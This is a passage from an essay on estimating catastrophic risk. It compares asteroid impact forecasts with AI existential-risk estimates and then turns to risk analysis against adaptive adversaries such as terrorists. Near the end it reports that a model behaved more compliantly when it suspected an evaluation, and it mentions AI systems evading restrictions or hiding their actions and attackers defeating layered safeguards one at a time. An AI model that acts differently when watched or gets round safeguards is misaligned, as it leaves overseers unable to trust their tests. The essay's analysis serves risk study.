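With only three hits, one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate to about 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 17,000. But other methods give similar results. A 1958 estimate, made when far fewer asteroids were known, was 1 in 22,000, and two from the 2020s were 1 in 25,000. The eight estimates that Nugent and colleagues collected, including their own, range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100,000.

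Small asteroids are far more common than large ones, and astronomers use this magnitude-frequency relation to estimate the frequency of impacts too rare to observe. They can check the relation for both small and large asteroids. Tricarico (2016), in *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*, found that his predicted rate of small impacts agreed well with the record of fireballs. He also estimated that there are 920 near-Earth asteroids more than about 1 km across, give or take 10. Astronomers can track a population that small one by one and exclude from the calculation any asteroid whose orbit misses the Earth. Nugent and colleagues point out that no known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting us, so discoveries have arguably already removed 38% to 55% of the risk from asteroids larger than 140 metres.

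### How 2024 YR4 went from 3% to zero

When astronomers find a new asteroid, they have only a few nights of observations, and many slightly different orbits fit them. The impact probability is the share of those orbits that hit Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to cause severe damage across a local region, and some of its possible orbits hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By 22 January the probability of impact was about 0.5% and rising. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculate such probabilities separately, and they met that week to find out why their results differed slightly. According to slides from the International Asteroid Warning Network, IAWN (2025), they agreed that small differences didn't matter but that all three should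 cross 1% together, which they did on 27 January. In the slides' worst-case projection, further observations would raise the probability above 20%.

NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and then to 0.004%. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a peak of 2.8% and a fall to 0.001%. The agency explains that an impact probability often rises before it drops to zero.

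The risk to the Moon, which lasted another year, shows why. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, describe the asteroid's path in 2032 with one coordinate. After the 2025 observations, the best estimate of this coordinate was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread gives about a 4% probability of impact.

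If new observations had halved the standard deviation without moving the best estimate, the probability would have risen to 6.3%, because more of the curve would have been near the window. If they had cut the standard deviation to an eighth of its original value, the probability would have fallen to about 0.15%, because the window would have been far out in the tail.

In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. The estimate moved to −280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km. This put the edge of the window 28 standard deviations away, and NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact. The latest study, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), estimates that the asteroid is about 61 metres wide and confirms that it cannot hit the Earth or the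 Moon for at least 100 years.

The estimate changed because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's orbit, which stayed the same throughout. The 3.1% was correct given the observations available on 18 February. If astronomers issued a hundred such forecasts, they should expect about three impacts. Within a week, further observations had largely settled whether the asteroid would hit.

### What an impact would do to people

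The consequences for people are much harder to calculate. The largest impacts could throw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis, but nobody has observed one, so researchers rely on evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and ancient craters.

For simplicity, many studies assume a threshold size above which an asteroid impact becomes a global catastrophe. In *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*, Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2019) examined the model that NASA's assessments used for these effects and described it as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". They found that global effects dominated the long-term risk, and that the most important assumption was the threshold at which those effects began.

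The probability of a global catastrophe can depend heavily on how large an asteroid must be to cause one. Mark Boslough, a member of a panel advising the US government on asteroids, showed this in his dissent from the panel's report, *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). His best estimate of the threshold was 3 km. Astronomers had apparently found every near-Earth asteroid above that size, and none would hit this century, so the probability was zero, leaving aside comets from the outer solar system. If the threshold was 1.5 km, about 30 asteroids remained undiscovered and the probability was 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000.

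Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, argues that the asteroid size threshold for global catastrophe is deeply uncertain and may not exist. How many people die after a year of failed harvests depends on stored food, trade and whether governments cooperate, none of which changes abruptly at a particular diameter. He also thinks governments should consider the danger that asteroids as small as 1 metre across could set off a nuclear war by mistake. Researchers usually treat asteroids as the best-understood global catastrophic risk, and Baum concludes that if even this risk is poorly understood, then so are nuclear war and pandemics.

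The probability of an existential catastrophe caused by an asteroid is the measured probability of an impact multiplied by a judgement of how likely an impact is to cause such a catastrophe. Asteroid estimates therefore rely partly on judgement, as AI estimates do. But the catastrophe cannot be more likely than the impact, so the measured probability sets an upper limit on the risk even if the judgement is badly wrong. AI risk has no measured component that could set such a limit.

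### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar cases, reasoning from a reliable theory or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. People have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that every event is unique to some degree and that choosing a reference class always takes judgement. But they think these and the other proposed classes provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

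Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike because gravity and impact energy are physical quantities. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far less well founded than anything in asteroid science. Even a correct estimate would not show how likely people are to lose control of such a system.

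That leaves personal judgement, which would deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a record is nearly useless for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second is badly wrong about rare events, which are the ones that matter here. But a common rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so the second loses only about 0.01 points each time such an event doesn't occur. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better, or about a trillion under another standard rule.

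This argument is right about very small probabilities. We cannot tell from a forecaster's good record on elections whether their 1% for AI should have been one in a million. But the same ignorance also counts against confident low estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument unevenly. They say of policies that restrict AI development that "they are likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a claim about the size and direction of an effect on existential risk. One reader replied that uncertainty should also lead governments to want policies that help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government but not evidence that the risk is low.

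### Would more evidence bring agreement?

Defenders of subjective probabilities usually answer critics by saying that evidence will eventually correct the estimates. People who start far apart should converge if they keep updating on the same observations. A 2026 online essay accepts the whole Bayesian method behind this answer but argues that estimates of AI risk still won't converge.

Its author calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework leads to roughly the same value from the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical. Suppose one person is 90% sure an asteroid will hit and another is 10% sure. Both then learn of a telescope observation that is a million times as likely if the asteroid will miss as if it will hit. The first person's probability drops to about 1 in 110,000 and the second's to 1 in 9 million, so both can ignore the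 risk.

Suppose the same two people disagree about whether advanced AI would be fatal, and another year passes without a disaster. If a quiet year was equally likely under both of their theories, neither has reason to change their estimate. Even evidence that was 1.2 times as likely under the theory that AI would be fatal would raise their estimates only to 92% and 12%. Some evidence may even push their estimates further apart. If a new AI system finds thousands of security flaws, one person may see a dangerous capability and the other a tool for defenders.

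The author also objects that no one could confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", since humanity might recover a thousand years later. This is a real problem for estimates of existential catastrophe, but it hardly affects estimates of extinction.

One reply is that people can predict unprecedented events from known mechanisms. Astronomers on a planet that nothing large has ever hit might see a Moon-sized object heading towards them. They would have no reference class for the collision, but they would understand gravity and heat, and would be foolish to call the outcome unknowable. The essay's author agrees about the planet but answers that its astronomers accept the same physics, while people who disagree about AI dispute the mechanism itself.

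But the essay's conclusion assumes that rival theories of AI predict the same observations. This is true of years without a catastrophe, but less true of experiments. Someone who expects AI to resist correction and someone who expects it to stay obedient should predict different results when researchers test this on more capable systems. The mathematics shows what happens if the evidence cannot distinguish the theories. How well it can distinguish them depends on the particular theories and tests.

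*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best of these to close the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of twenty. This is much slower progress than with 2024 YR4, which took a week to settle, and it supports the essay's pessimism about the next few years. Several such questions together might close more of the gap.

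As a remedy, the essay proposes that opponents agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower both sides' probability estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly proposes frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can build up a track record on AGI itself.

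### What numbers people have produced

Many people have given numbers anyway. Freitas-Groff was the most open about the method, and got 0.005% over fifty years by comparing AI with alleged extinction threats and 6.7% by comparing it with the arrival of more capable species. An average of the two depends almost entirely on the weight given to the species comparison, because its figure is so much larger. A weight of 1% gives an average of 0.07%, a weight of 10% gives 0.7%, and equal weights give 3.4%.

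The largest organised attempt to estimate the probability of such catastrophes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease. The rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This gives people a reason to think hard, but it also rewards them for staying close to the consensus.

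The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds during months of discussion, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that afterwards a high estimate among the experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters. The participants had no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed, and gave the kind of reasons that anyone might give.

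Narayanan and Kapoor thought superforecasters deserved more trust than experts, if either group did, because people trained in forecasting often beat experts. The first results offer little support for this view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checked the forecasts on 38 questions that had since been answered, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had assigned an average probability of about 25% to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters about 10%.

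Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's short-run accuracy did not correlate significantly with their view of any long-run risk. These results therefore don't show that the experts' 3% is nearer the truth. Being surprised by a mathematics contest is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but no contest has tested whether powerful AI would then kill everyone.

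The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel repeatedly. In May and June 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the fast one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

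| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | Human extinction | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, concerned group | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
| Expert panel (2026), fast progress | More than 10% of people die | 10% |
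| Expert panel (2026), slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2% |

The figures in the table come from different people estimating different outcomes, so they don't show a trend. An event that kills a tenth of humanity is much easier to imagine than one that kills everybody, so a panel could answer 10% for the first and 1% for the second without contradicting itself. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction website Metaculus gave a mean of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. As worded, that outcome isn't limited to AI.

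The 2026 survey is most useful for comparing its two scenarios. The same people judged both, and they think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is fast. That ratio depends less on how pessimistic they are in general than the 10% figure does.

### From small accidents to large ones

Asteroid scientists extrapolate from many small impacts to a few large ones. Someone could try the same with AI by collecting incidents, ranking them by harm, fitting a curve and extending it to the worst case.

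The first difficulty is estimating how often the deadliest AI accidents would happen from how often smaller ones do. Suppose that AI accidents killing at least 50 people happen once a decade. If an accident ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, one that killed all eight billion people would happen once every 1.6 billion years. But if an accident ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare, it would happen about once every 126,000 years. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and a short list of accidents with similar death tolls would hardly help us choose between the two assumptions. Astronomers avoid this problem because they have counted the large asteroids too.

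The second difficulty is that extrapolating from small events to large ones works only if the same process produces both. Asteroids meet this condition, since a 10-metre asteroid and a 10-kilometre one orbit the Sun under the same gravity. The assumption is doubtful even for volcanoes, because super-eruptions may have a different mechanism from ordinary ones.

The panel's forecasts suggest that its members expect the largest AI disasters to happen in a different way from smaller ones. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. The median for a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by the same date was 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with fast progress. That catastrophe would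 kill at least 16 million times as many people as the 50 required for the smaller event, yet the forecasters thought it only 12 to 62 times less likely. For one curve to fit both answers, an event ten times as deadly would have to be less than twice as rare, which seems a less natural reading than two different processes. The curve would be flatter still if it left out the smaller events that would kill nobody and count only for their cost.

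When an error in AI software shuts down a power station, the system has failed at its task, and engineers switch it off and repair it. In a loss of control, the system is good enough at what it is doing that engineers cannot stop it. Improving AI should reduce the first kind of failure but might increase the danger of the second, so accidents could become rarer while the risk of losing control rose. In that case, extrapolating from the frequency of power cuts would wrongly suggest that the risk of losing control was falling.

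Some incidents seem relevant to loss of control, such as a system getting round a restriction or hiding what it has done. Researchers could count these and rank them by how hard they were to stop. But companies replace their AI systems within months, whereas most of the asteroids that astronomers count today will still be there in a thousand years. Deliberate attacks may be better suited to extrapolation, because a criminal who uses AI to shut down fifty hospitals is doing much the same thing as one who shuts down a single hospital.

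### Deciding with a number nobody can check

People often have to act on probabilities that they cannot measure. Suppose that a safeguard would cost $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe whose cost we put at $100 trillion. (All three numbers are invented.) It is worth buying if the probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion, so p > 0.1%.

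The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament would both buy the safeguard, although their estimates differed by a factor of eight. They would need to settle that disagreement only if it changed the decision. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and if they decline, they are acting as if the probability were below 0.1% or the safeguard did not work.

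If the measure costs $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 10%. Both medians are below that, but the estimate from the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration is above it. Whether an expensive measure is worth taking therefore depends largely on whose forecast is used. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for such measures. They argue that individuals and companies may act on a guess, but that a government that limits what people can do owes them a justification, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

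The calculation also assumes that the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, and for AI nobody has measured that fraction either.

### Putting asteroids and AI in one table

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known attempt to rank these dangers together. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 from super-eruptions, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. His total for all risks, including some not listed here, was 1 in 6. Ord presented these as his own rough estimates and warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

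The asteroid figure is based on thousands of tracked orbits, whereas another careful person could have put the AI figure at 1 in 300. The numbers alone don't show this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor mention research by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two equal estimates can call for different policies if one has better evidence behind it or a narrower range of reasonable opinion about it. For example, an official with a research budget might learn far more by spending it on the AI estimate.

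Adding the estimates together hides how much less certain the AI estimate is than the asteroid one. AI makes up more than half of Ord's total and asteroids about 1 part in 170,000, so the total has all the uncertainty of the AI estimate, and the precision of the asteroid estimate doesn't reduce it. People also drop details when they repeat such numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating the probability of existential catastrophe within a hundred years, which includes outcomes that some people survive.

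The figures may also differ in how much human action they include. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, it is easy to say what the asteroid risk would be if nobody did anything about it. With no human activity there would be no AI, and so no risk from it. It is also hard to imagine companies making AI more capable while taking no care to control it, because customers want systems that do as they ask, so some of the safety work is part of making the product. Ord's estimates allow for people responding to the dangers as they grow. His 1 in 10 is therefore partly a forecast about governments and companies, and it could be wrong even if he were right about the technology.

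Comparing risks in a table also requires someone to choose which risks to include. Boslough wrote his dissent because the committee had removed climate change from a table of yearly deaths that included asteroids. The asteroid figure was 91 deaths a year, an average over long periods in which nobody dies and very rare events that might kill hundreds of millions. The climate figure, from the World Health Organization, was 150,000. Boslough objected that climate change was more like a large impact than anything else in the table was, since most deaths from such an impact would come from a sudden change in the climate. He calculated that a climate catastrophe this century was 40,000 times as likely as an asteroid one if the world was easily harmed, and "infinitely more probable" on his best assumptions. The second ratio was infinite because he divided by an asteroid risk of zero. A ratio is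 no more reliable than the weaker of its two estimates, and this one depended on the guess that the threshold was 3 km.

Ord's ranking is more robust than his numbers. In his table, AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids. If he overestimated AI by a factor of 100 and underestimated asteroids by a factor of ten, AI would still be 100 times as dangerous. To reverse the order, a critic has to believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is below about 1 in a million. That may be true, but it is a very confident claim about a technology that has repeatedly surprised forecasters, and pointing out that Ord guessed is not enough to support it.

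The ranking is much less secure among the dangers that people create. Ord's figure for AI is only three times his figure for engineered pandemics, and by his own account either could be wrong by a factor of three. A government choosing between the two would do better to compare what each programme would achieve for its cost than to rely on the ranking. It could estimate this with some confidence for asteroids, because it knows how many remain undiscovered and roughly what a telescope costs.

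## What changes when a danger can respond to its defenders?

When NASA announced that the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit the Earth, the announcement did not change the asteroid's path. If a government announced which port terrorists were most likely to attack, the terrorists might choose a different port, or they might attack that one because of the announcement. An adaptive adversary is an opponent that observes defences and changes its behaviour in response. Risk analysts disagree about whether methods designed for earthquakes and reactor accidents work against such an opponent, and much of their debate has been about terrorism.

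### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. DHS took its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts break a possible accident into a chain of events, estimate the chance of each event given the earlier ones, and multiply these chances. DHS's chain had 17 stages, starting with how often a group would attack. Later stages included which target and agent the group would choose and whether anyone would detect the release. Experts supplied probabilities even for the terrorists' decisions.

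The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the National Research Council to review the department's model of bioterrorism risk, and the council's committee reported in 2008. A chapter of that review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, argued that the probabilities of an adversary's choices should be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". DHS had asked experts to guess those choices in advance. The committee thought analysts should instead work out what each attack would achieve against the existing defences, then infer which one a capable group would choose. Because the experts' guesses were fixed inputs, if scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would rise, but its probability that terrorists would pick that agent would stay the same.

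The committee also found plain mistakes. If a group has a 90% chance of escaping capture after each further attack, it should carry out ten attacks on average before being stopped. The model's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement offered after the committee complained gave 91. Mistakes like these are easy to fix, but the treatment of terrorists' decisions was part of the model's design.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), committee members Parnell, Borio and colleagues used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to explain the problem. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airliners as weapons, and that multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a figure too small to worry anyone.

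This explanation is incomplete, because a small probability can be correct. If thousands of plots are possible, each one is unlikely, and the total risk can still be large. The mistake is to average over the plots when the attacker chooses among them. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of attacking this year and could carry out any of 1,000 plots, of which 999 would kill 3 people each and one would kill 3,000. If the group chose at random, an attack would kill about 6 people on average, and the expected toll for the year would be 0.6 deaths. If it chooses the deadliest plot, the expected toll is 300 deaths, 500 times as high.

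*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the National Academies' report, proposes several replacements for DHS's existing model. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The National Academies committee recommended that nobody use the existing model to make decisions until DHS had corrected it.

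DHS (2008) answered with a technical note by the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They agreed that terrorists adapt, but said that every probability depends on what we know when we estimate it. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack against today's defences, and estimate it again after adding a new one. For example, protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would deter terrorists from trying to use them, so an analyst should lower the probability of that kind of attack. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also pointed out that rankings are easier to judge than absolute chances. Few people could say how likely a group is to attack with radioactive material in the next ten years, but many would agree that it is likelier than an attack with a nuclear bomb.

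Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven leading specialists. Five agreed with them, and the other two had reservations but wanted to add other methods rather than abandon this one. The poll is weaker support than it looks, because the specialists were judging the method in general and did not necessarily know DHS's model.

I don't think the two positions are far apart in principle, because anyone who re-estimates an attack's probability after each new defence has to ask how the attacker would react.

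The practical difference is whether the answer comes from an expert's judgement or from an explicit model of the attacker's aims. A later National Academies committee advised DHS in *The Path Forward* to keep the usual framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while "fully appreciating the complexity" of each term for terrorism.

### Two sites and one guard

Suppose that a country has two sites, A worth 100 and B worth 60, and can protect only one. Protection is perfect, and a strike destroys an unprotected site. A natural hazard will strike one of the two, and 80% of the time it strikes A. With no protection, the expected loss is

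0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

Protecting A cuts this to 12, while protecting B only cuts it to 80.

Suppose the danger is instead an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible and can see which site has the guard. If the country protects A, the attacker hits B and the loss is 60. If it protects B, the attacker hits A and the loss is 100. Protecting A is still the better choice, but the loss is five times the loss calculated for the hazard. This is true even if 80% of past attacks were on A, because the attackers chose their targets before the guard arrived.

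The country can do better by hiding its choice. If it protects A with probability q, an attack on A costs 100(1 − q) on average and an attack on B costs 60q. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the best the country can do is to make them equal:

100(1 − q) = 60q, so q = 0.625.

Either attack then has an expected loss of 37.5, provided the attacker doesn't know where the guard is. If the attacker always found out, the expected loss would be 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 100 = 75, which is worse than openly protecting A. Hiding the choice is better than openly protecting A only if the attacker discovers it less than 60% of the time.

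If the country can divide its protection, it doesn't need secrecy. Spending 62.5% of the budget on A and the rest on B also limits the damage to 37.5 wherever the attack comes, provided each site's loss falls in proportion to the spending there. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the general problem in *Nature plays with dice*. They showed that a defender should concentrate on the sites where spending prevents the most loss if the threat is random, but spread its spending to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites if the opponent is strategic.

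Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. In the two-site example, dividing it in proportion to value happens to give the right answer, but it no longer does once a third site worth 20 is added. The best plan leaves that site unprotected because its value is less than 37.5. Proportional division would spend a ninth of the budget there and raise the possible loss at A to 44.

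If the danger turns out to be a natural hazard, dividing the budget to prepare for an enemy still loses 37.5, about three times as much as protecting only A.

### Attackers who do their own research

Ezell and colleagues restated their defence in 2010, writing that there was "no fundamental difference" between judging probabilities for terrorism and for natural systems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may act on information the defender lacks.

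In one hypothetical example, an attacker can choose between two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack of either kind would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll of one attack to 100,000, or of both to 200,000 each. B looks like the attacker's better option, so under a conventional analysis the defender spends the whole budget on defending against B.

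But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only against B saves an average of

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while covering both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender had the right success probabilities for both attacks and still chose the worse plan.

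An estimate can also change the outcome if attackers read it. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. Attackers might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem too difficult. They would then choose the middle one, making the ranking wrong. Less confident attackers might instead copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

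Brown and Cox advise defenders to consider everything the attacker might know and to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. This works only if the defender can limit what the attacker might be able to do. The National Academies proposal included limits on terrorists' money and technology. Such limits are much harder to set for future AI systems, and without them a worst-case analysis does little to help defenders decide which safeguard to adopt first.

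By the paper's own numbers, a defender is at greater risk from an attacker who can research both attacks thoroughly than from one who has to guess. The research will sometimes show the attacker that neither attack would work, so the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. But every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. The paper's claim that thorough research minimizes the defender's risk therefore does not follow, but the paper is right about deterrence. Defenders can prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that none would work, which they cannot do with an earthquake.

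### Three ways in which AI risk responds

People who misuse AI are the closest match to the terrorists in this literature. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for cyberattacks. If one company stops its model from helping with such attacks, criminals can switch to another company's model, just as the attacker switched from site A to site B. The restriction may still be worthwhile, because the other model may be less capable.

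Companies that develop AI also react to one another. The National Academies chapter describes security problems in which each party's reason to invest in protection depends on what the others do. The result can be a "perverse equilibrium" in which nobody invests, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

Suppose two AI companies each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would cost both of them 100. Either company can remove its own 20% chance by spending 18 on precautions.

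| | Rival takes precautions | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes precautions | 18 | 38 |
| Company does not | 20 | 36 |

The figures are the company's expected costs. If its rival takes precautions, the company should too, because its cost is 18 with precautions and 20 without. If its rival doesn't, the company should save its money, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway. The companies could therefore settle on both taking precautions, which costs each of them 18, or on neither taking them, which costs each 36.

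This problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Here a company will take precautions if it has good reason to believe that its rival will, and an outside inspector could provide that reason. But competition can remove this solution. If a company that skips precautions also takes customers worth 5 from a careful rival, its cost in the bottom left of the table falls from 20 to 15. Skipping precautions is then cheaper whatever the rival does, so an assurance that the rival will be careful is no longer enough to make a company careful too.

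The AI systems themselves may also respond. According to AAP, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Unlike the responses of criminals and companies, this one would not come from people, and it affects the evidence everyone else relies on.

### Why past attacks can mislead

Insurers and volcanologists estimate future risk from past events. Brown and Cox use invented data to show how this can fail when attackers choose their methods.

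| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for either group of attackers. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will spend the budget on A. If stronger defences against A push the elite attackers towards B, more of their attacks will succeed.

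Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in data that involve no attackers, such as hospital records. When there are attackers, acting on the misleading figure can make matters worse, because they adapt to what defenders do. A company that counts successful attempts to misuse its AI model could make the same mistake if the most skilled users have so far preferred one method.

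AI also has few comparable cases, and any of them may stop being useful for estimating risk as soon as defenders respond. The committee that reviewed DHS's model thought that any terrorist attack, successful or not, would change all of the model's probabilities.

### Why layers of defence may fail together

Engineers often combine several imperfect safeguards. If each of three safeguards misses 1 harmful request in 100, and they fail independently, only 1 harmful request in a million will get past all three. But if 1 in 1,000 gets past all three for the same reason, the overall failure rate is about a thousand times as high.

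Natural hazards can cause shared failures too. A flood may disable a power station's main and backup generators together. Unlike a flood, an attacker can search for a weakness and, after finding one, use it every time. The 1-in-1,000 figure applies to ordinary requests, so it doesn't predict how often someone who knows which request to make will succeed.

An attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt may be able to defeat the safeguards one at a time. If each of three independent safeguards lets through about one attempt in 100, getting past all three at once by luck would take about a million attempts, but getting past them separately, and keeping each success, would take about 300.

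The National Academies chapter gives the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 as its example of defences that depended on one another. In Malta, terrorists used an airline with minimal security to check in a bag containing a bomb. Workers transferred the bag to another flight in Frankfurt and then to Flight 103 in London. Neither Frankfurt nor London inspected it, because each assumed that Malta had done so.

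AI developers and their customers could make a similar mistake. A hospital might assume that the developer had tested a model for medical use, while the developer assumed that the hospital would. Using one AI model to monitor another may also protect less than it seems to, if the two were trained in similar ways and therefore miss similar problems.

### Why a good test result may mean little

A car behaves the same way in a crash test as it would in an equally severe crash on the road, so engineers can use the test to predict what would happen in a real crash. Such predictions are less reliable if the thing they are testing behaves differently when it detects a test.

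When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being evaluated, according to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news. Anthropic said that suspecting an evaluation had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, generally making it more compliant with safety expectations.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a single failure. Under the standard used for the looser survival bound, a relative likelihood of 0.1, its failure rate is below

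2.303 / 1,000 ≈ 0.23%.

Now suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises to 2.3%. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper bound, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

Anthropic replied that this behaviour was not stopping it from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6. It cited improvements to its tests, tools for examining what happens inside the model, and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. The pilots are probably the best of these checks because they involve real use. But they can reveal only problems that arise during the pilot, and the rarest and most serious ones may not.

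### The case against treating AI as an opponent

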